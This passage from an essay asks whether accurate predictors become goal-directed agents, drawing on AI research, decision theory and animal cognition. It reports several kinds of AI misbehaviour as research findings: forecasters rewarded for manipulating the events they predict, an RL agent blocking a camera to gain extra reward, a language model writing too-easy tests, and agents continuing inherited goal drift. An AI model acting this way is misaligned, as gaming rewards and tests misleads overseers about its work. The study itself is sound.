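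The photograph example is less convincing than the chess one. A program that reports too many pandas is biased towards a label, but it does nothing to bring about more pandas. But a definition that counts this bias as a goal is generous, and an accurate predictor that has no goal under it won't have one under a stricter definition either.

Bengio and colleagues want to build a powerful AI, *Scientist AI*, that remains a predictor. One part, the world model, would produce theories about what caused the data and weight them by how short they are and how well they fit, much as AIXI weights its programs. The other part, the inference machine, would use the weighted theories to give the probability of an answer to any question. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a physicist who has to plan experiments to predict well seems to be a problem for this design. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the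 AI could propose experiments based on how much they would probably reduce uncertainty, and that people could carry them out.

A goal might still get into the system as part of a learned theory. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely, because hidden instructions make a theory longer, and 10 extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. Pursuing a hidden plan would also use computing power the network needs for accurate predictions. The argument is weaker if a goal would take only a few extra bits. A model of human behaviour already has to represent people making plans, and language models do look ahead to some extent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models selected later words before producing the words in between. Redirecting this existing machinery might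 take far fewer bits than building it. Bengio and colleagues accept that this possibility needs more research.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

All of this assumes that the predictor can't affect what it predicts. Suppose instead that a well-known forecasting system announces whether a bank will fail. If it says "likely", customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 95 per cent of the time. If it says "unlikely", the bank fails 20 per cent of the time. The system attaches the correct probability to each announcement, so its forecasts are *calibrated* either way. Its expected log loss is:

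- "Likely": −(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20
- "Unlikely": −(0.20 × ln 0.20 + 0.80 × ln 0.80) ≈ 0.50

Both forecasts are honest, but the first has a lower loss because it makes the outcome more certain. A system that chose its forecasts to be as accurate as possible would therefore cause the bank to fail. If saying "unlikely" cut the failure rate to 1 per cent, the loss would be only 0.06, and the system would reassure the customers instead. It keeps one end, predictability, and varies the means, so it passes James's test for a goal.

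Whether training produces such a system depends on where the outcomes come from. Suppose the system learns from past records of banks and of what other forecasters announced about them. It will learn that 95 per cent of banks failed after one announcement and 20 per cent after the other. Those banks have already failed or survived, so the system can't change what happens to them and can lower its loss only by estimating both rates accurately.

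Now suppose the developers publish the system's own forecasts, wait for the results, and reinforce whatever led to a low loss. If the system starts by announcing "likely" half the time, its average loss is 0.35. The "likely" forecasts have a lower loss, so training makes them more frequent, and the average falls towards 0.20. Training therefore also makes bank failures more frequent, although nobody asked for them and the system needn't represent that its forecasts cause them, just as a habit learner needn't represent the box.

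Training a system on the results of its own forecasts doesn't always have this effect. The developers might treat each batch of results as new records and adjust the forecasts to match. If the system always announced "likely", 95 per cent of banks would fail, and if it always announced "unlikely", 20 per cent would. Either way, the results would fit the forecast, so training would leave the system unchanged. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a *fixed point*, because it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication. This system affects the banks but doesn't steer them towards either outcome, since the fixed point it settles on depends on where it started.

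A forecaster that chooses its forecasts to keep its loss low may do better with a false forecast. For example, suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes an event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.6p.

| Published forecast | True probability after publication | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent | 68 per cent | 0.67 |
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 0.73 |

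Only the first forecast is a fixed point, but the second has a lower loss despite being wrong by 12 percentage points. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that the usual rules for rewarding honest forecasters can reward manipulation when forecasts affect events. In toy simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 per cent. They also prove that for yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can bring the best forecast as close as we like to a fixed point if the forecaster's influence is limited. This is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

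*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy, making forecasters compete. If each forecaster's score depends on how much better it does than a rival, it gains no advantage by making bank failures more predictable, because the rival benefits equally. All these results are about which forecasts would score well, and they don't show that any trained network has learned to manipulate events.

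Another option is to ask for *conditional* forecasts, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies. The system would report both figures, 95 and 20 per cent, and people would choose the announcement. But if people always choose the action with the better forecast, they never find out whether the forecast for the rejected action was accurate, and a forecaster could exploit this. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites an earlier result that people can get accurate conditional forecasts if they sometimes choose at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen.

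Bengio and colleagues would train Scientist AI only on fixed data, so that it has no incentive to influence events. But the question of whether a bank will fail can still have two correct answers if customers react to the prediction, and something has to determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the answer. This question has a single correct answer, say 30 per cent, but that figure may no longer hold once customers read it. A second copy of the system could estimate whether revealing the answer would do harm.

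### Imitating people who have goals

Human writing is full of people pursuing goals. To continue an email from someone negotiating a pay rise, a model has to write what such a person would write, and a good continuation may well win the rise if sent. Bengio and colleagues point out that the goal need not appear in the prompt, because the model can infer it from the kind of person who seems to be writing. They worry that models will reproduce bad goals in this way, along with common goals such as self-preservation.

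Bostrom's argument allowed for an anthropologist who predicts what a community will praise without sharing its values. The model could likewise be said to predict a negotiator without being one. But the anthropologist doesn't act on the predictions. If the model's prediction is itself the next email, then predicting the negotiator produces the same words as negotiating.

The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose a network learns to predict robots' moves from records of planners whose goal was the right-hand box. In some of these runs, the planners learned that the box was empty and turned left. If the network then controls a robot, it will open the right-hand box unless it is told that the box is empty, in which case it will turn left. It therefore passes the devaluation test, although it was never rewarded for opening a box.

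Butlin denies that mimics like this are agents, because their training took no account of their outputs' consequences. The planners considered the consequences, and the network copied the resulting moves. This test may be a good way to decide what counts as an agent, but it doesn't help predict which box will open, at least in situations that the records cover. The network's history matters more in unfamiliar situations. If somebody builds a new kind of obstacle, a planner can work out a route round it, while the mimic will cope only if it has learned to copy the planning as well as the moves.

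A system that learns to imitate an enormous amount of human behaviour can still choose goals in ways that people don't. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals in a task from cognitive science. One of them was Centaur, a language model further trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using a single solution they had found or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little.

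Scientist AI is supposed to avoid imitation by separating "somebody wrote this" from "this is true". A text predictor trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns something about what people write. Scientist AI would also estimate whether the sentence is true, and treat its truth as one possible reason somebody wrote it, alongside the writer's motives. It would then use people's goals to explain what they write, without answering as if it were one of them. This part of the plan is still speculative, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers had tried the methods it relies on only with short theories in particular fields.

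### A loop that acts on predictions

A model that only predicts does not act by itself. A developer can make it act by writing a program, called *scaffolding*, that gets a prediction from the model, carries it out, and feeds the result back in. According to Bengio and colleagues, even a language model with no training beyond predicting text can be used to pursue goals if the scaffolding includes the goal in the model's input at every step. The model then produces what a person with that goal would probably have written.

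The loop can also supply a goal in less obvious ways. Suppose a network has learned from the records of 1,000 robots that started in cell 1, 800 of which went straight to the right box and 200 straight to the left one. In cell 1 it gives a move to the right a probability of 80 per cent. In cells 2 and 3 the probability is 100 per cent, because only robots heading for the right box got that far. The records also include which box was each robot's goal.

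| What the loop does | Runs that open the right box | Runs that open the left box |
|---|---|---|
| Picks each move at random, using the predicted probabilities | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Always makes the most probable move | 100 per cent | None |
| Adds "this robot wants the left box", then makes the most probable move | None | 100 per cent |

All three rows use the same network. In the second row, the rule "make the most probable move" turns a mixture of tendencies into a robot that always goes right, though the developer may have thought of the rule as a technical detail. In the third row, the loop explicitly supplies a goal.

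A more capable loop could plan. Butlin imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would reply to each thing it might say. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its words on that basis, it would be taking instrumental actions. Like the robot arm that planned with V-JEPA 2, this chatbot would combine a predictor with a way of scoring the predictions.

Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, which is meant to stop it from following a plan across several answers. But a user's program could store the answers and feed them back, so the design alone can't prevent this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a second copy of the system block any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high, and that laws restrict such uses.

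### Tests on language models

The most direct test would be to give the same task to a language model before and after its further training, and compare how the two versions went about it. If only the later version worked towards the goal, this would be good evidence that prediction alone wasn't enough. Recent studies of goals in language models have mostly used finished models, so they can't separate the effects of learning to predict from the effects of later training.

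In one experiment that Arghal and colleagues cite, Kenneth Li and others trained a network only to predict moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. So learning to predict can give a network a model of its world. The unscored corridor robot has this kind of knowledge too, and such knowledge doesn't include a preference for winning.

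Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether finished models use the abilities they have. Many measures of goal-directedness give credit for success, which a weak but determined system may not achieve. Everitt and colleagues therefore compared each model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

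In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. Suppose the model has five blocks to choose from. Towers made from two random blocks would average 15 cm. When measuring is its only job, the model measures accurately enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice, out of the 2 cm its measuring ability allows, so its score is 0.75. It would score 1 if its towers averaged 17 cm, even though a perfect builder would average 17.5 cm.

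The team tested eight models from three companies in spring 2025, running each task 30 times. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia text. Most models fell short of a full score. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

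These results show that a model can have an ability without using it for a given goal, as we would expect on the Humean view. They don't show what the models would have done without their further training. The models may also have had competing goals, since developers often train them to keep answers short. A low score could also come from imitation, because a model that predicted what a slightly careless builder would do would measure each block only once too.

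Arghal and colleagues studied both the internal workings and the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal square, one step at a time. It chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it could handle an instrumental goal.

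The model sometimes went for the key even when there was no door. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training had given it a tendency that competed with the goal in its prompt, as we would expect from imitation. Testing the version of the model that existed before its further training would help to show whether prediction was the source of this tendency.

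The team also trained small programs to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map that usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many mistakes may have come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches could be luck. The programs also predicted the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

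Arghal and colleagues' evidence of an internal goal in GPT-OSS-20B is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, where altering a network's record of its plan changed its moves. GPT-OSS-20B's choices didn't change when the team altered its activity at single layers, only when they altered all the layers at once. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the map and plan they decoded guided the model.

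Newer agents can keep to a goal for a long time. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, gave agents written specifications for 108 computer games and had them build each one from an empty folder, which took around 1,000 calls to the model. Another language model then judged whether a sample of each agent's operations still served the task. It judged that 100 per cent did for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1 per cent for Kimi K3. On the largest games, Kimi K3 did worst in the first quarter of the work, not the last, and most of its lapses were breaches of procedure, such as writing code when it should only have been planning.

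GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end of large builds, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal. Such cases are hard to classify, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is still no standard measure of when adaptation becomes drift. An agent can also keep its task but change in other ways. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 long coding sessions to test leading models and found that they could drift from their usual manner as assistants.

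Bai and colleagues' agents may have had a lasting preference for finishing the game. But the model also reread the project's history at almost every step, and a good predictor that read a long record of somebody building a game would predict more building. We can't tell which explanation is right as long as the record and the goal would both lead the model to keep building.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents managing a simulated fund to maximise profit, while messages and news urged them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal almost perfectly. The team then gave the other models a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal, and had them take over for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although both had resisted the same pressure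 when they started afresh. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

In another experiment, each model followed the profit goal for 15 steps, and the team then rewrote the original instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit, as one would predict from their past behaviour. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched to the new goal. Both Claude versions had a record of pursuing profit, so reasoning may help a model depart from its past behaviour when its instructions change.

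## Whether the pursuit would be short-sighted

An agent can keep to a goal for many steps, as most of the models managing the simulated fund did, and still pursue it short-sightedly. AI researchers use "myopia" for several such faults, which have different causes.

An agent may be short-sighted because it predicts the results of its actions only a few steps ahead (*short look-ahead*). It may foresee a distant outcome but give it little weight because it is distant (*steep discounting*). Its training may have counted only the immediate result of each action. Or it may disregard what it will want later.

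| Kind of myopia | What goes wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Short look-ahead | Distant outcomes never enter the agent's forecasts | Its capacities |
| Steep discounting | Distant outcomes count for little | Its goal |
| Training on immediate results | Feedback on an action never reflects its later effects | Its history, which may affect either |
| No concern for future desires | What the agent will want later counts for nothing now | Its goal |

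An agent with perfect prediction and means-ends reasoning couldn't have a short look-ahead, but it could still discount the future steeply or ignore its own later desires.

### Not foreseeing and not caring

In the corridor, the left box scores 1 and is one move away, while the right box scores 5 and is three moves away. Suppose the robot multiplies a score by a discount factor γ for each move. The left box is then worth γ and the right box 5γ³, so the robot goes right if γ is above about 0.447 (the square root of 1/5).

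| Discount factor | Left box | Right box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.645 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | Right |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | Left |

A robot that doesn't discount but looks only two moves ahead also goes left, because its search doesn't reach the right box. We can distinguish it from the robot with a discount factor of 0.4 by raising the right box's score. The discounting robot changes direction once that score passes 6.25, but the other robot would go left even if the score were a million. More computing power would let that robot look far enough ahead to find the right box. It wouldn't change what the discounting robot does, because that robot's search already includes the right box.

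A short look-ahead does less harm if the agent has a good estimate of how promising each position is. Chess programs use such estimates because they can rarely search to the end of a game. If the two-move robot had learned that cell 3 is worth about 5, it would go right, because cell 3 is within its look-ahead.

An agent can seem to discount the future when it is only being cautious about uncertain rewards. Suppose the robot gives future rewards full weight, but each box has a 60 per cent chance of vanishing during every move. The left box is then worth 0.4 on average and the right box 0.32, so the robot goes left. Animals' patience is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Why might animals remember?* notes that in many environments a larger, later reward is too uncertain to be worth waiting for, so an animal that takes a smaller one at once may be choosing well.

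### Choosing a horizon

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has unlimited look-ahead, but somebody still has to decide how much of the future counts. Its formula adds up rewards until a last step, m, and its behaviour can depend on m. Suppose it can either pull a lever for a reward of 1 at every step, or spend ten steps without reward building a machine that then gives 2 at every step. Building the machine earns more only if there are more than 20 steps in total.

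| Last step that counts | Total from the lever | Total from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 |

Removing the last step doesn't solve the problem, because both totals are then infinite and neither is larger. A discount factor makes the totals finite, but somebody has to choose the factor too. AIXI would build the machine if the factor were above about 0.933 and pull the lever if it were below. Better forecasts wouldn't determine which last step or discount factor to use, since even an agent that knew it would stop working at step 20 could care about step 30 if its scoring covered that step.

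### Plans that an agent undoes

With a constant discount factor, an agent that learns nothing new keeps to its plan, because waiting a step changes the value of both boxes in the same proportion and their order stays the same. But people often seem to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, gives the example of deciding to wrench a plaster off your leg in five minutes' time. In advance, a moment's agony seems better than easing the plaster off hair by hair, but when the time comes, you change your mind.

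The corridor robot does the same if it divides each box's score by one plus the number of steps until it opens the box. Suppose the left box scores 3 and the right box 5, and the robot must charge its battery in cell 1 before it can move.

| Charging steps left | Left box | Right box | Preferred box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 | 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56 | Right |
| 3 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 | Right |
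| 1 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 | Neither |
| 0 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.50 | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 | Left |

The robot plans to go right and then goes left, though only the time has changed. If it could predict this, it would have a reason to lock the left box while it was still charging. Better prediction would therefore help it act on its earlier preferences, but these would still conflict with its later ones.

People's dislike of waiting for pain can hide this kind of discounting. In another of Parfit's examples, a patient can have a painful treatment now, or wait a year for equipment that makes it half as painful. The patient also cares half as much about pain a year away, so the later treatment should seem only a quarter as bad. But the patient may still choose the more painful treatment now to avoid a year of dread. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that this patient gives full weight to the future.

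### Training on immediate results

A habit learner normally learns to go right in cell 1 because it credits a move for where the move leads. If its training counts only immediate reward, going right earns 5 in cell 3 but nothing in cells 1 and 2. Going left in cell 1 earns 1, so the learner goes left from there however long it trains.

Some researchers want to use this limitation for safety. In a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski describe an agent that considers only immediate rewards as the extreme case of myopia, and say that myopic agents have weaker incentives to pursue instrumental goals. A robot trained this way would have no reason to charge its battery for a later trip, or to tamper with anything to get more reward later.

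The learner would also be bad at tasks that take several steps. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed getting round this by having an overseer add points straight away for how promising each action looks. In the corridor, an overseer who knew about the right box could give 2 points for going right in cells 1 and 2. The learner would then go right from cell 1, using the overseer's foresight instead of its own.

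In one of the team's experiments, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole, and the run ended when a camera recorded a box going in. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in others for extra reward. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and received a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. Training with the overseer's approval prevented both behaviours, because blocking the camera or writing an easy test brings reward only later, and the overseer saw no merit in either.

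This is good evidence that the period over which training counts rewards affects which plans an agent learns. The method doesn't protect against a trick that earns reward in a single step, and the agent may miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

Training on immediate results doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. A network that imitates planners is graded on one move at a time, but it will still learn to charge its battery before a long trip if the planners always did.

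### Future Tuesdays

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He looks far ahead, has no general discount rate, and has no false beliefs. He would choose a more painful operation because it falls on a Tuesday, knowing that it will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Parfit thought him irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony to mild pain.

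A corridor robot can have the same peculiarity. Suppose its scoring ignores any box opened at step 3 and counts all others in full. Going straight to the right-hand box would open it at step 3 and score 0. The robot therefore waits one step, goes right, and opens the box at step 4 for the full 5 points. It needs accurate forecasts and careful planning to do this.

Parfit used the example to raise doubts about more familiar attitudes. He also imagined a man who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because the three weeks count as only one and a half. Two months later, both pains would fall within the next twelve months, and he would wish he had chosen differently. People who care gradually less about the future as it gets further away don't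 draw such an arbitrary line, and Parfit thought their attitude was easier to defend.

Bostrom needed only to claim that the man's prediction and planning could be perfect. This seems right, but the man's life still wouldn't run smoothly. Parfit's man cares about pain in the normal way while it is Tuesday, so just after midnight he would try to cancel the operation. On Monday he would foresee this and try to make cancelling impossible.

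The philosopher Sharon Street made this point in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), and suggested considering a man who is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street compared him to a Buddhist monk who calmly walks on hot coals. The man feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so his preference no longer seems obviously irrational.

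*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that this man may only be avoiding suffering, which happens to be easy for him on Tuesdays. We could test this by asking him to choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when somebody will have tricked him into thinking it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering, not about which day it is. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man. This is a strong reply to Street's defence, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's use of the example, because an excellent planner could make either choice.

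### Whether means-ends reasoning leads to prudence

An agent can also neglect its future desires without discounting anything. Suppose each box in the corridor needs its own key, both keys are in cell 1, and the robot can carry only one. The right box scores 5 now, but the robot knows that its owner will swap the scores after its first move. It takes the key to the right box because it chooses by its current scores. After the swap it wants the left box and can't open it. Its forecasts were correct, and it took the best means to the end it had at the time.

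Thomas Nagel thought a theory of reasons must be wrong if it approves of such choices. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that reasons are timeless. Someone who will have a reason to speak Italian on holiday next year has a reason to start learning it now, even if they don't feel like it. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, lists what Nagel found absurd in the view that only present desires give reasons. On that view, I could have no reason to prepare for something I know I will want, and I could have a reason to do something now that I expect to have reason to undo later. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* discusses an example in which somebody has a passing desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. If the desire will be gone by then, it seems odd to go out and buy one.

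MacIntosh replies that such conflicts are limited for a fully rational agent, which changes its preferences only when the change serves the ones it already has. Suppose other people will help shorten my prison sentence only if I come to care about keeping agreements for its own sake. My present wish for a shorter sentence then gives me a reason to acquire this concern. MacIntosh adds that demanding any more prudence than this would disrespect the reasons people have now. His reply works for changes that an agent chooses, but hunger and old age change what people want without their choosing it, and the robot likewise has no choice when its owner swaps its scores.

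Korsgaard agrees with Nagel that prudence isn't just a matter of taking means to ends. The rule about means doesn't require anyone to prefer their long-term satisfaction to what they want at the moment. She thinks people overlook this because they assume that everyone "really" wants whatever is best for them overall. Someone who mistakes a glass of vinegar for vodka doesn't really want to drink it. But an addict who knows what heroin does may still want it, and a person who fears the dentist's drill more than future toothache isn't confused about the facts either. That person will go to the dentist only if the thought that going would be better overall motivates them, even though their fear is the stronger desire.

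Korsgaard thinks reason may require something less specific, which she calls *balancing*. People have several projects and should consider how pursuing one affects the others. Even efficiency depends on this, because the usual reason to save time on one project is to have more for the rest. A planner with a single utility function needs no further balancing, because the function already ranks every outcome on one scale. But whoever wrote the function also decided how much the planner's later desires would count.

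A Humean can explain ordinary prudence by the fact that most people want their future desires to be satisfied. The designer of the robot with the keys could give it a similar desire by scoring each box at the value it will have when the robot opens it. The robot would then take the key to the left box. So an agent with only prediction and means-ends reasoning can be prudent if its scoring includes its later desires, but those two capacities will not add those desires to the scoring.

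### Planning ahead without thinking ahead

Andreou (2004) argues in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning* that good means-ends reasoning doesn't require thinking a plan through, even when there is plenty of time. She calls planning myopic when you form an intention without considering whether you will be able to carry it out, or have reason to, when the time comes. For example, you might intend to finish a paper tomorrow even though a moment's thought about your chores would show that you won't. Andreou distinguishes this from discounting, because a myopic planner may care just as much about tomorrow.

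Her example of a rational myopic planner is a *belief-economizing* agent, who predicts her own future choices only when her goals require it. If a fund charges a stiff penalty for withdrawals within six months, the agent considers before investing whether she is likely to need the money in that time. If she can withdraw it freely, she doesn't put effort into the question.

Such an agent could do well in Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours earlier. Once you have been paid, drinking seems pointless. But if you foresee tonight that you won't drink, you apparently can't intend to, so you get nothing.

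Philosophers have mostly argued about whether drinking the toxin would be rational. Andreou suggests that drinking it may be irrational even though forming the intention to drink it isn't. The belief-economizing agent sees that the intention will earn her a million dollars, which would be well worth having even if she drank the toxin. She therefore doesn't need to predict whether she will drink it, and she forms the intention without doing so.

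Andreou accepts that this may not work for someone who always has the correct theory of rationality in mind, because they would be sure they wouldn't drink. An agent that automatically predicts the result of everything it might do would have the same difficulty. It would foresee that it wouldn't drink, so it might be unable to form the intention to drink and earn the money, which a less thorough predictor would collect.

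The billionaire case is unusual, but Andreou thinks people often skip predictions in this way. On evenings when she can sleep late the next day, she intends to watch just one television programme and doesn't ask whether she will stop there. Going to bed late would do little harm, so the prediction isn't worth the effort. Her argument shows that thinking less about the future can be good means-ends reasoning when the answer wouldn't change what to do now, but it doesn't support neglecting consequences that matter.

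### Animals and needs they do not yet feel

According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can set aside present desires to provide for different ones they will have later, as when a well-fed person buys food for tomorrow. Many animals store food for the winter, but they could do this by instinct, without forecasting hunger. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that provides for a future need in an unfamiliar situation.

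Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested California scrub-jays, birds that hide food and recover it later. On six mornings, the researchers shut each bird in one of two compartments, only one of which ever contained breakfast. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store it. One evening, the birds unexpectedly received whole pieces of food, which they could store in both compartments. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds stored an average of 16.3 pieces in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, the birds got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to store in each compartment the food it lacked.

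The birds had only one opportunity to store food, so they couldn't have been repeating something that had worked before. But they might have been following a simpler rule, such as spreading each kind of food evenly. This would protect them against a thief that raids one kind of food, and it doesn't require predicting the next morning.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which planning and the evenness rule lead to opposite choices. Over nine days, nine jays visited three compartments in rotation, while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts.

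| Compartment | Food on its three days | Next food if the pattern continues | A planner should store | The evenness rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| B | Macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| C | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |

The jays did neither, and spread their stores about equally over the compartments. A second experiment alternated food with no food and had the same result. These results weaken both explanations for Eurasian jays, but the birds may not have worked out the pattern. It was much harder than the one in Raby's experiment, where each compartment was the same every time.

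Other experiments put a bird's present desire in conflict with its future one. A jay that has eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in it. Sérgio Correia and colleagues (2007) fed scrub-jays in this way before they stored food and again before they recovered it, so that some birds would later want the food they were tired of when storing. These birds came to store more of that food. But as Amodio and colleagues explain, they had three storing sessions and could have learned from the first recovery which food was better to store. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* also reports Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis's objection that the birds hadn't preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

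Scrub-jays may not take account of how long they will have to wait, either. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, birds stored food for recovery after delays ranging from 7 minutes to 49 hours, and showed no preference for shorter delays. They may have valued food equally at every delay, like a robot with a discount factor of 1, or they may not have represented the delays at all.

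Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts (2006) tested whether squirrel monkeys would take future thirst into account when choosing between one date and four. Dates make monkeys thirsty, and the experimenters took the water away during each test. They returned the water after half an hour if the monkey had chosen one date, but only after three hours if it had chosen four. The monkeys gradually switched to choosing one date. Rats failed a similar test, and so did rhesus monkeys in a later study, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*. Because the switch was gradual, the squirrel monkeys may have learned from the results of earlier choices, as a habit learner would.

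Great apes and ravens can prepare for a later task. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) let bonobos and orangutans choose from two useful tools and six useless ones, then sent them to wait in another room for an hour. The apes often took a useful tool with them and brought it back to get a reward. *Why might animals remember?* reports that in other experiments, chimpanzees and orangutans sometimes chose a tool for later over an immediate reward. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) found that five ravens could choose tools, or tokens to exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they needed them.

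Critics replied that the tools and tokens had already been paired with food and might have become attractive in themselves. Johan Lind (2018) showed in simulations that a fairly simple learning process could produce results like those of the apes and ravens. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* considers a study of New Caledonian crows more convincing, because researchers from opposing sides of the debate designed it together and included controls for such explanations. The crows used what they had learned to choose tools for particular future tasks.

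The crow study is good evidence of look-ahead, but it doesn't refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A crow that saves a tool to get food later may already want the food, in which case it is planning for a desire it has now. The jay and monkey experiments test the hypothesis more directly, but learning from earlier results could explain much of what those animals did.

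## Whether the pursuit would be mindless

An agent can look far ahead, give later outcomes their full weight, and still pursue something pointless. If the corridor robot's owner typed 5 for the right box by mistake, the robot will charge its battery, fetch a key and plan its way round obstacles to open a box that contains only dust. People who call this mindless may be making any of three different criticisms.

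Suppose the owner needs medicine, which is in the left-hand box. One robot is trying to get the medicine but wrongly believes it is in the right-hand box. It could also go to that box by misreading an instruction, if the owner told it to open "the right box" and meant the correct one. Another robot is trying to do whatever its owner wants but doesn't know why she wants a box opened, so it goes by the number she typed. A third is trying only to open the right-hand box, even though it knows that the box holds dust, that its owner needs medicine, and that she will be upset.

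| Charge | What the robot's scoring rewards | What it fails to predict | Effect of better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misunderstands the world or its instructions | Getting the medicine out | Where the medicine is | It goes left |
| It doesn't grasp what its goal is for | Doing what its owner wants | Why she wants a box opened | It goes left |
| It grasps this and doesn't care | Opening the right box | Nothing | It still goes right |

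More than one of these criticisms may apply to a real system. But if an agent predicted everything correctly, the only one that could apply is that it doesn't care.

### Misunderstanding and common sense

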